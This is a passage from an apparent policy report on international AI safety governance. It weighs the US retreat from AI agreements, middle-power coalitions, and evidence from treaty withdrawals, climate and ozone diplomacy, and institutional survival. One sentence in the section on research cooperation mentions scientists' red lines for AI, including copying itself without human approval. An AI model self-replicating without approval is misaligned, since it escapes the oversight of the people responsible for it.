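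*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the same goal but starts with the United States and China. It treats their participation as key to any AI agreement and has the two governments lead the coalition, with other powerful states joining its governing council later. People who want nearly the same treaty therefore disagree about whether other states can begin without the leading ones.

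*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) makes a less demanding proposal, that technically capable middle powers act as go-betweens. The United States and China can't credibly check each other's AI capabilities or promises, so a third country that both trust could mediate and certify. This would work only if both let that country inspect their AI systems, and Chatham House thinks China can't accept outside access to confidential models and training processes.

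CEPS's *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (2026) concerns international order in general, but it makes a practical suggestion for choosing members, which is to start from an existing club and remove the United States. Without the United States, the G7 has six countries, and the G20 members that also belong to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, number ten. Keohane's argument supports this approach, since these governments already know how to work together. CEPS acknowledges hard cases, including Brazil, which is outside the OECD, and India, whose democratic record is disputed.

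AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa and discussed a coalition on AI guardrails that Canada might lead, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Some of those involved feared that the United States was no longer acting in good faith on AI safety.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more cautious about what such a group could achieve. It finds that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have ample money, talent and industrial strength, but can't match the United States or China across the whole of AI. It argues that their best opportunity is in robotics and industrial AI, which would give them bargaining power but little direct control over the most capable general-purpose models.

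### Whether AI safety needs what the leaver has

The main objection is that the landmine and trade agreements didn't depend on anything the United States controlled. Finland could destroy its own mines, and Japan could trade with Australia, whatever Washington did. But AI safety cooperation depends on frontier developers, which answer to the government that has left. Heinkelmann-Wild expects other states to be less willing to take over in such cases, because they get less for their effort.

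Optimists reply that AI safety involves several tasks. Britain can test a model that an American company has built, and the EU can set conditions for selling one. Both activities still need some help from developers. Chatham House points out that regulators depend on companies' own reports and on voluntary access agreements. It also notes that Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, less than the major companies spend in a week. More money from other governments would pay for better tests, but it would not give them a right to see unreleased models.

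This is one reason *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) calls the existing testing network a starting point and urges the United States and Britain to share their results with other countries. The paper's plan still includes the United States.

Schwab and colleagues make a more modest argument. They accept that middle powers acting individually can't write treaties that bind frontier developers, but argue that these states can build the machinery such treaties would need and fix the gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement. Chatham House thinks coordinated rules are unlikely for now but expects that a crisis could change governments' minds. If Keohane is right about how hard it is to start from nothing, a testing network that survives until such a crisis would be worth having even if it had restrained nobody. It could give a returning government working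 methods and experienced staff within weeks, while building them from scratch might take years.

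## The view that little is lost, or that leaving is right

A state that leaves a testing network may not take much away if the network has restrained nobody. Some people therefore think recent AI agreements required too little for an exit to matter. The US government argues instead that global AI governance is heading in the wrong direction and that the country is right to stay out. A person can hold either view without the other. A diplomat who wanted strong global rules could still think the Paris declaration too weak to fight over, and an official who opposed such rules could fear that they would change a great deal.

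### What a good compliance record can hide

By the early 1990s, several scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaty promises even though treaties rarely impose penalties. They concluded that cooperation depends more on clear rules and technical help than on punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that this record of compliance may only reflect which treaties states choose to sign.

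They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. The players make equally few mistakes in both, so she decides rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may simply have switched to easier music. States likewise tend to avoid treaties they expect to break.

To allow for this, Downs and his co-authors measure a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would do without it. Suppose a government would test 30 AI models a year on its own, and an agreement obliges it to test 32. It tests 32 and reports perfect compliance. If it then leaves the agreement and goes back to testing 30, the direct loss is two tests a year.

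Their model of a trade agreement suggests why deep treaties are rare. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. The more they agree to cut, the more both gain, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains do, so the threat of retaliation has to grow too. States that won't punish cheating are therefore left with shallow agreements. In the model's example, the threat of two periods of higher tariffs is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

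The history of arms control partly supports this view. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans weren't building any. Its successor let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, but its members broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

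Most AI agreements look shallow by this measure. The summit declarations and the network of institutes never limited what American companies could build, so the direct effect of leaving them is probably small.

However, Downs and colleagues were writing about treaties that make states give something up. Governments also benefit from agreements that nobody is tempted to break. A common test format, for example, lets Canada rely on a test result from Britain. Depth also doesn't account for how a state's exit affects others. It may discourage them even if the state that leaves changes little about its own behaviour.

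### Whether an unwilling member is better outside

A leading state's exit might even help. In 2017, shortly before President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, the climate policy researcher Luke Kemp argued in *Better out than in* that a hostile American government could do more damage inside the agreement than outside it. He set out four risks for general readers in *The world will be better off if Trump withdraws*, published in The Conversation.

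| Risk | What leaving would change, on this argument |
|---|---|
| The United States misses its emissions target | Nothing, since the agreement doesn't oblige it to meet the target |
| It cuts climate aid to poorer countries | Nothing, since the agreement doesn't oblige it to pay more |
| Other states do less or leave | Little, since they respond more to what it does at home |
| It obstructs the negotiations | A lot, since only a member has a veto |

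The last risk mattered because governments were still writing the detailed rules of the Paris Agreement. Kemp also hoped that an American exit would push the EU and China to lead together, perhaps by taxing carbon-intensive imports.

Both sides of this debate cite the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. Kemp points out that after President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, the other governments rallied and finished its rules. Pickering, McGee and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, reply that none of them raised its own target to make up for the missing American cuts. Australia cited the American absence as a main reason for not joining, and Canada withdrew in 2011 partly for the same reason. The remaining states also needed Russia to ratify before the treaty could take effect, and gave it concessions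 in return. The United States meanwhile set up a rival Asia-Pacific group based on voluntary pledges. The group weakened the UN process for a time before it faded.

The same researchers say they can't tell whether climate policy would have gone better with the United States inside the Paris Agreement, because the US government cut climate policies at home and announced its exit within months of each other. In Climate Strategies' *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, they conclude only that it is hard to be confident that leaving was better.

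The United States remained in the Paris Agreement until November 2020, which partly tests the fear that an unwilling member will obstruct negotiations. It caused some trouble but did not wreck them. American diplomats kept a low profile at the 2017 talks. In December 2018 governments adopted most of the agreement's detailed rules, although the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" a major UN scientific report.

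The argument is strongest where an institution needs every member's consent. AI summit declarations don't need it, since the other governments can go ahead when one refuses to sign, as they did in Paris. But hosts may weaken a text in the hope of winning a signature. A reluctant member of the testing network can also influence what the network measures. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, six months after the American institute did, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by a recent graduate. The timing is some evidence that the Americans asked for the change, but it doesn't prove it.

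The energy policy scholar Jason Bordoff (2017) argued that the Trump administration would have cut American climate action even if it had stayed in the Paris Agreement, but that leaving still damaged American leadership and the prospects for stronger global policy later.

### The American government's reasons

The US government objects to global AI governance, but not for being too weak. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide and for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In the plan, the administration also promised to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". The administration is worried about free-riding on technology, whereas the free-riding discussed in the AI safety literature is mostly by states that leave safety work to others.

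Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes the administration's complaint in the plan that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or had let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan still supported cooperation among like-minded nations. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

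Officials repeated this position in June 2026. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said on 1 June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He saw potential benefits in cooperating with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. On 25 June, at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group, he urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the same meeting that companies, not governments, had built the most advanced AI, and dismissed "the myth of AI global governance", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

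President Trump made a similar case to Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The Indian news agency IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House press pool notes, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. Opposing all robust regulation would rule out strong rules at home as well. President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

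The claim that global bodies slow innovation is hard to combine with the claim that current agreements require little, because leaving undemanding agreements would do little to free American companies. The UN scientific panel doesn't recommend policies, so it can hardly be holding anyone back. But officials may reasonably fear that a harmless body will grow into a regulator. Supporters of these bodies often hope for that, so the two sides partly agree about what the bodies could become and disagree about whether it would be good.

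The concern about rivals writing the rules is reasonable, but it is a better argument for attending meetings than for avoiding them. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, according to Tanner and colleagues. The American government hasn't avoided every meeting, and that month it sent a White House adviser to the UN's Global Dialogue to speak for AI adoption and economic growth. A government that attends mainly to resist new rules is close to the unwilling member that Kemp feared.

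The theory of depth gives some support to the preference for like-minded partners. Downs and colleagues suggest that a group may do better to exclude states that would often break the rules, because the others can then set and enforce stricter ones. So far, though, the American-led effort is small but has not produced strict rules. The statement on AI opportunity that the United States and 34 other nations signed at the June summit endorses a pro-growth approach and puts no limits on developers. A group without China also cannot settle limits with the United States' main rival. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September fits the stated preference for work on concrete harms much better.

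The administration may also have fewer like-minded partners on safety than the number of signatures suggests. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, describes the administration and its allies as isolated in insisting that AI development should accelerate without governments setting ground rules. Many governments want American investment and technology, and signing a statement about opportunity is an easy way to stay on good terms with the United States.

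### Safety measures at home

Defenders of the American position can point to a fair amount of safety work that doesn't depend on an international agreement. According to the entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, the plan prioritizes evaluations, national security assessments, biosecurity and research on how models work.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release, and a classified process for deciding which models to cover. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, in addition to the testing agreements it announced in May 2026.

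The government has also used compulsory powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models worldwide and restored access on 1 July. No international AI institution could have imposed such controls. But officials were reportedly concerned that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence users might obtain the models, and preventing that is only one part of AI safety.

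If the government would have taken the same measures had it been a committed member of every AI agreement, its exit has done little to reduce its domestic effort, which strongly supports the view that little is lost. But the measures are weaker than they may sound. Tanner and colleagues note that the June order doesn't directly mention testing, and that it gives only a consultative role to the standards agency that houses the testing centre. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, and early drafts had included a longer and stricter review.

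A president can reverse such measures quickly. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI safety order within hours of taking office in January 2025, and in June 2026 he replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. A successor could do the same to the June order, and companies could stop volunteering. But a government can abandon a summit declaration just as easily. Reversibility is a good reason to prefer a binding treaty to domestic measures, but it is little reason to prefer the non-binding agreements from which the United States has actually stepped back.

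Domestic measures also do less to reassure other countries. Chinese officials deciding whether to restrict their own developers can't learn much from a classified American process. Similarly, Pickering and colleagues point out that major economies were already acting on climate change before the Paris Agreement. They still sought promises from one another, first in bilateral deals and then in the agreement itself, because they didn't think it was enough to watch what others did at home.

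### Research that carried on

Some cooperation between American and Chinese researchers continued while their governments moved apart. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. They published a joint glossary of AI terms in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. At a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, scientists from both countries agreed on "red lines" that AI shouldn't cross, including copying itself without human approval. A 2025 conference in Singapore produced a statement of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries.

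China Focus gives three main reasons why these exchanges survived. Both countries face the same technical risks, AI has no body as mature as the UN's climate science panel to assess them, and many of the researchers know one another from earlier jobs. Foundations also paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, so neither government could end them by cutting a budget. By contrast, climate cooperation between the two countries had depended on senior politicians and shrank when they lost interest.

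The essay also claims that research cooperation intensified after 2025, but it supports this with a list of events and no comparison with earlier years. These exchanges never relied on official agreements, so their survival is only weak evidence that such agreements are dispensable. The exchanges also have little influence on policy, and only governments can make developers respect the red lines that scientists agree on. No process brings the glossary's definitions into American technical standards, for example, and most of the researchers who attend these talks have little contact with the people who advise Congress on competition with China. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes some Western researchers doubt their independence.

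### How a weak ozone treaty led to a strong one

People who judge an agreement by what it requires today can miss what it might become. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (a different treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties) required very little. Scientists suspected that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to limit CFCs, but the European Community resisted. Governments promised only general measures, research, monitoring and information sharing, and agreed to keep talking about CFCs.

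Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and restricted trade with non-members. In 1990 they agreed to end that use almost entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Every UN member state eventually joined.

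A government that left the Vienna Convention in 1986 would have given up almost no obligations, but it might have weakened the negotiations that produced the Montreal Protocol. We can't be sure how much the convention contributed, since the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica might have led to a treaty anyway. But because of the convention, diplomats and scientists were already working on the problem when the evidence became alarming.

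Downs and colleagues doubt that even the Montreal Protocol required much beyond what states would have done anyway. They point out that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it, and quote economists who concluded that it codified cuts polluters were already willing to make. This may be true of the early cuts, though companies could also have made them because they expected the rules. The argument is less convincing for the later phase-out, even allowing for cheaper substitutes.

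The ozone effort also had the support of the United States, which had the largest CFC industry and pushed for controls. AI cooperation now lacks that kind of support from a leading state, and without it a shallow agreement may stay shallow. Downs and his co-authors cite a plan to protect the Mediterranean. Governments reached consensus on it by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

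The chance of a stronger agreement could matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI testing network prevents one serious incident a decade, and a binding agreement that grew out of it would prevent another 20. If a supportive leading state's exit cuts the chance of that agreement from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the expected result is three fewer incidents prevented each decade, or three times what the network prevents today. But if the state would have blocked the agreement from inside, the chance was already only 5 per cent, and its exit does not lower it.

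The present American administration would probably have opposed a binding agreement even if it had stayed, so its exit may do little to reduce the chance of one while it is in office. The exit would do more harm if it made it harder for a more willing successor to return, or if the institutions had decayed by then.

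## What past withdrawals did to other states and to institutions

If a future American government wanted to return to AI safety cooperation, it would need partners that still trusted the United States and institutions that still worked. How hard it would be to return depends on the effects of leaving, as distinct from the effects of the disputes and political changes that led to it. None of the evidence on this comes from AI, but states have left treaties and organisations hundreds of times since 1945, and political scientists have studied the consequences.

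### Whether others trust the leaver less

Other states may be less willing to enter new treaties with a government that has left one. This is hard to show, because states often leave when relations are already bad, and bad relations would reduce the number of new agreements anyway. Schmidt addressed this problem in *Damaged Relations* by comparing a treaty's remaining members with similar states that had never belonged to it.

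The data come from the UN's public register of treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified 2,579 multilateral treaties 74,255 times. A state left while the others remained bound only 572 times. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which the state was the first to leave, because a state that leaves fifth may be following the other four, and its partners may have expected it to leave.

For each year, Schmidt then counted how many treaties each state ratified that the leaver had already joined. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so Canada's score towards the United States that year was four. The score depends on what Canada does, since the United States is already in the treaties.

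Suppose that the remaining members join the leaver in an average of 1.5 treaties before its exit and 0.5 afterwards. Meanwhile, the average for states outside the treaty falls from one to 0.5, perhaps because there are fewer new treaties for anybody to ratify. The members' average fell by one and the outsiders' by 0.5, so the estimated effect of the exit is a loss of half a treaty per member. Statisticians call this method *difference-in-differences*. It gives the right answer only if both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount if nobody had left. To make that more likely, Schmidt matched each member with outsiders that had ratified treaties with the leaver at a similar rate over the previous four years, traded with it about as much, and resembled the member in power and level of democracy.

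In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with that state, relative to the matched outsiders. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. For an average treaty, which has about 25 members, this means the remaining members together made about 339 such ratifications over the seven years instead of about 368.

Schmidt also reran the analysis as though each exit had happened two years earlier. If relations had already been getting worse, there should have been a drop after these earlier dates too, but there wasn't. The outsiders' ratifications barely changed after the real exits. This counts against the idea that leaving damages a state's reputation everywhere, since any government can learn of a withdrawal. Schmidt concludes that states react mainly when they shared the broken commitment.

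The method can't separate the effects of an exit from the effects of other events at the same time. If a new president left a treaty and started a trade dispute with its members in the same month, the estimated effect of the exit would include the effect of the dispute. The members may also have cared more about the treaty's subject than the outsiders did, and matching on trade and power wouldn't fully account for that difference.

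The drop in ratifications was larger when the departing state was a major power, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the treaty was the founding charter of an international organisation. All three conditions would apply if the United States left a large AI organisation. Leaving an economic or security treaty also reduced ratifications in other fields, much more than leaving a human rights or environmental treaty did. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and the effect on other fields was weaker when Schmidt removed treaties that belonged to both groups.

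### France and NATO in 1966

Schmidt's main case is France's departure from NATO's status of forces agreement, which sets out the legal position of one member's troops on another's territory. President Charles de Gaulle announced the departure in March 1966, and American troops had to leave the country. France's allies had plenty of warning, since de Gaulle had campaigned on a break with NATO in 1958 and NATO began preparing for one in 1965. Newspapers around the world covered the announcement, so governments outside the alliance could judge France's reliability as easily as its allies could.

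The allies were angry anyway. When de Gaulle told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the troops must go, Rusk asked whether that included the Americans buried in French military cemeteries. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials not to retaliate, but senior American and West German officials tried to punish France by pressing for extra concessions in the negotiations that followed.

Governments outside the alliance reacted very differently. *The Japan Times* ran 46 articles mentioning France and NATO that March and April, 20 of them on the front page, but reported no statements on the crisis by Japanese officials. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France.

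From 1966, NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France, relative to non-members. Their ratifications returned to the old level by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. This recovery may be unusual, because across Schmidt's cases ratifications fell about as much whether or not the state that withdrew had changed leaders. A later US president who wanted to cooperate might therefore still meet some reluctance from other states.

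France's allies also found some things easier to do without it. Britain used the crisis to revive its attempt to join the European Economic Community, and the United States pushed through a round of world trade talks. The United States, the Soviet Union and others concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France didn't join until 1992. The 7.9 per cent drop covers only cooperation with the state that leaves, so total cooperation may fall by less if the remaining states make more agreements among themselves.

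These results apply only loosely to AI. The UN register covers binding treaties that states formally left, so it omits non-binding declarations, members that stop taking part without withdrawing, and states that never signed. Governments probably resent the end of a political promise less than the end of a legal one, so the penalty would probably be smaller for most of today's AI commitments. Even the full 7.9 per cent would be a modest penalty for a government that wanted to leave for other reasons.

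### Whether other states follow

Much of the harm from lost trust falls on the state that leaves. A series of further exits would do more harm to the states that stay, and it is central to the cascade that pessimists fear.

One state's withdrawal does not usually lead others to leave, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief for the UN University. Most withdrawals come from one state's complaint about one organisation. Exits cluster more often because one country leaves several organisations at once than because other countries follow it out. Canada, for example, left the UN's tourism body, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau after passing an austerity budget in the early 2010s.

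The same two researchers had seemed to find the opposite in 2019. They analysed 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945, and found that contagion was one of the main factors linked to withdrawal. Another was that a state's preferences had drifted away from those of other members.

Both findings can be true, because an exit can multiply a small risk and still leave it fairly small. Suppose an organisation has 40 remaining members, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaves is about 8 per cent. If another state's exit triples each member's risk to 0.6 per cent, that chance rises to about 21 per cent, which means that in almost four cases out of five nobody follows within the year.

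The findings also concern different kinds of states. The 2026 brief's reassuring general statement describes an average member's exit. For a leading state, what matters is the brief's exception for economically or politically powerful states, whose exits do make other exits more likely. The brief cites the 2019 study as evidence for this exception.

The brief's main example is the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps poorer countries build up their industries. Britain left in 2012, and by 2017 eight more states had followed: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia.

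However, when the United States left UNIDO in 1996, taking a quarter of its budget, the other large members supported the organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, recount that UNIDO cut its staff and restructured, and that Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms. Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. Members therefore responded better to the departure of the most powerful state than to Britain's 16 years later. Denmark helped to rescue UNIDO after the American exit but left after the British one, which suggests that a leader's exit doesn't determine what other members do.

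The eight states that left after Britain may also have shared its doubts about UNIDO without being influenced by its exit. The same uncertainty affects all the statistics on contagion. Several members of the International Whaling Commission threatened to leave in 1959 and again in 1982, and some did, because they disliked changes to its whaling rules. No leading state had left first. A researcher who looked only at the dates might mistake these threats and exits for contagion, when the governments were objecting to the same decisions.

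A similar mistake would be easy to make with AI. Rivalry could push several governments out of an agreement within months of one another, and the first to leave would appear to have led the others. The 2019 link between exits is therefore better read as an upper limit on contagion than as an estimate of it.

### What others learn from watching an exit

In democracies, a further exit may need voters' support, and voters can see how the first one turned out. The political scientist Stefanie Walter has studied how Brexit affected public opinion in other countries. An exit that goes well encourages people elsewhere to think their own country could leave too, while one that goes badly deters them.

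Britain's departure from the EU mostly deterred other members from leaving, although some commentators had expected the 2016 referendum to start the EU's collapse. Other Europeans watched Britain struggle through the negotiations and then lose trade, investment and freedom of movement. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that public support for integration rose in other member states.

The remaining members partly determine how attractive leaving looks, which creates a dilemma that Walter examined with Ignacio Jurado and Sandra León. If the remaining members offer the leaving state generous terms, they keep more of the benefits of cooperation, but other members may want the same terms. Refusing discourages others from leaving, but the remaining members then lose some of those benefits.

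The network of AI institutes would face this choice if a member left and asked to keep seeing unpublished test results. Sharing them could help its government fix a model that threatens everyone. But confidential results are one of the few benefits the network can reserve for members, and the remaining members might wonder why they should keep paying for tests.

Deterrence would probably be weaker for AI than it was for Brexit. Leaving the EU affected people's jobs and right to live abroad, whereas few voters would notice that their country had left a testing network. Few would notice that another country had left and done well, so public opinion may matter little either way. Walter's evidence comes from the EU, and researchers haven't yet tested the idea across many organisations.

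Members can also make concessions before a state leaves. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. The other members agreed to changes that lowered American costs, and Trump withdrew the threat. The concessions kept an important member in the union, but governments may also have learned that threats work.

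In Verfassungsblog's *The right lessons from Trump 1.0* (2024), Heinkelmann-Wild argues that the United States is most likely to leave institutions where it has the least control. It stayed in the World Trade Organization, where it could block decisions it disliked, and left the Paris climate agreement, where it couldn't. Heinkelmann-Wild therefore suggests that European governments offer the United States senior positions, concessions on particular policies or even a veto, even though these privileges may weaken decision-making.

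*(De-)Coding "America First"* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2025) examined 41 challenges to 24 institutions during Trump's first term and found that most of the institutions withstood them. It recommends balancing appeasement with leadership by other states, which is sensible but leaves open how much to concede. Giving a veto to the state with the most frontier developers could be worse for an AI safety agreement than losing that state, because it could use the veto to protect those developers from every serious rule. Concessions on costs or confidentiality would be much safer.

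By some calculations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say, about 90 per cent of states' threats to withdraw are never carried out. That may be partly because other members give way, but a group that treated every threat as a real exit would concede far too much.

### Whether the institution survives

If Keohane is right that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, it matters how often withdrawals end them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 international organisations between 1909 and 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, unless it merged with another body or had a successor. By this definition, 136 died, about a quarter of the total, and the average risk of death was 0.7 per cent a year.

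A survival model estimated how a withdrawal in one year changed an organisation's risk of dying in the next. It controlled for other influences such as the organisation's size, region and purpose, and the two world wars. A withdrawal by an average member made no detectable difference to that risk. Only 7 per cent of the organisations that died had ever had a member withdraw.

Withdrawals by several members made no clear difference either. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft of the same study, had found that an organisation was more likely to die as a larger share of its members left. In the published version, the risk still looks slightly higher when more states leave, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

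Founding members are the exception. The published estimate implies that a founder's exit multiplies an institution's risk of death in the following year by about five, though anything from about 1.4 to 20 would fit the data. Five times the average risk would be a little under 4 per cent a year, which is worrying, but the institution would still be very likely to survive the year.

A founder's exit may also be a symptom of an organisation's decline. The United States and Brazil helped found the International Tin Council, which tried to keep tin prices up. When its treaty expired in 1982, neither country signed the new one, and the council dissolved in 1990. But new technology had reduced demand for tin and producers outside the council were oversupplying the market, so the council might well have failed even if both countries had stayed.

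For economically powerful states, the result is the opposite. The estimated risk of an organisation dying in the year after such a state leaves is practically zero. An estimate that extreme usually means that no organisation in the data died in that year, so it is poor evidence that the exit protected them. The plain counts are more informative. Powerful states left 51 organisations, of which 44 survived and five died. The United States alone left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and none died.

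These counts are good evidence that organisations usually outlive a powerful member's exit. They are weaker evidence about exits by the world's leading states, because the study counts any of an organisation's three largest economies as powerful, even one that is small by world standards. The United States is often both a powerful member and a founder, and the study gives no estimate for that combination because it tests the two characteristics in separate models.

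Some exits may help the remaining states cooperate by removing an obstacle. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American departure from the World Health Organization may have made it easier for the others to agree on a pandemic treaty. This would be hard to test, since nobody can rerun the negotiations with the United States taking part.

Organisations also did better when the state that left later came back. This may be a reason for members to try hard to win a leaver back, but a state can only rejoin an organisation that still exists, so the organisation's survival may explain many of the returns.

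The International Bauxite Association is the most relevant warning for AI. Countries that mined bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, set it up in 1974. Australia, which produced 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it was leaving. The association lost money and influence over the market, other important members left, and it eventually dissolved. Its purpose depended on controlling a large share of the ore, so the remaining members couldn't make up for Australia's departure by paying more. An agreement to limit frontier AI would be in a similar position if it lost the state where most frontier developers are based.

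### What happened after 115 American exits

An organisation can survive for decades while achieving almost nothing, so Heinkelmann-Wild used a stricter test than survival in the 2021 paper that set out the theory of lost resources and lost legitimacy. The paper draws on ExitUS, a database of 115 hard and soft exits by the United States from international organisations and agreements between 1945 and 2020.

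Heinkelmann-Wild compared each institution in the ten years before and after the American exit, using three measures:

- Participation, meaning the number of members or ratifications.
- Commitment. For an organisation, this meant that the other members filled the gap in the budget. For an agreement, it meant that they didn't increasingly reject its rules in public.
- Activity, meaning that regular meetings continued.

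An institution counted as resilient only if all three held steady or improved, and as decaying if any one declined. By this demanding standard, an organisation that kept every other member and held every meeting but couldn't replace the American money counted as decaying, just like one that had collapsed.

Even so, the institution was resilient in about 65 per cent of cases. This was true of 40 of the 50 exits from organisations (80 per cent) and 36 of the 65 exits from agreements (55 per cent). These add up to 76 cases, although the paper gives the total as 75. The rate was similar during the Cold War (70 per cent) and afterwards (64 per cent).

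Heinkelmann-Wild then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of an institution mattered when the others stayed the same.

| Feature | Change in the chance of resilience |
|---|---|
| Strong institutionalisation | About 38 percentage points higher |
| United States essential to the task, or working against it | About 29 points lower |
| Link to human rights | About 28 points higher |
| Each additional major power among the members | About 2.5 points higher |

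The paper's index of *institutionalisation* combines precise and binding rules, a large independent secretariat, and powers to monitor members, settle disputes and enforce decisions. The 38 points are presumably the difference between a weak institution and a strong one, because a gain that large for each extra feature would soon exceed 100 per cent.

Major powers that remain matter because they can replace the departing state's funding and persuade others to stay. One more major power makes little difference, but ten more would raise an institution's chance of resilience by roughly 25 percentage points. Human rights institutions may last because campaigners defend them and governments find it embarrassing to abandon them. It is unclear whether AI safety has similar support.

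The regression found no clear difference between hard and soft exits. A government that stays in name but stops paying or never ratifies may therefore do about as much harm as one that formally leaves. With only 115 cases, though, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### How far to trust these figures

The 65 per cent does not measure the effect of an American exit, because all 115 cases involve an exit and the study has no comparison group of similar institutions in which the United States stayed. Some of the 40 institutions that decayed might have done so anyway, and some of the resilient ones might have grown much faster with American support. Heinkelmann-Wild also acknowledges that the institutions the United States chooses to leave may differ from the rest in ways that affect their survival, and that the 2021 analysis did not correct for this.

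Heinkelmann-Wild judged American importance by whether newspapers, think tank reports and academic studies portrayed cooperation without the United States as pointless or described American attempts to undermine it. This measure is especially open to hindsight, because writers are more likely to call the United States indispensable once an institution has failed without it. It also combines two different problems, since the United States can control something that the task requires or can be hostile to a task that others could perform alone.

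Some of the results depend on the choice of measure. The number of major powers predicts resilience, but their share of the membership doesn't. The combined index of institutionalisation also predicts it, but the index's parts don't on their own. Heinkelmann-Wild treats these failures as a sign that the chosen measures are the right ones, but they could also mean that the findings are fragile.

The coding also doesn't measure how much of the problem an institution still covers. In the Verfassungsblog article, Heinkelmann-Wild lists the Trans-Pacific Partnership among the institutions that withstood an American exit, along with the Paris Agreement, the World Trade Organization and the UN Population Fund. The other eleven countries saved the trade agreement, but they produce only about a third of the output it would have covered with the United States in it. An AI agreement could likewise count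 as resilient even if it no longer covered most of the world's frontier development.

Recent exits are harder to judge because less time has passed. The paper used whatever years of data were available for exits after 2009, so it had at most about three years of evidence on the first Trump administration's exits.

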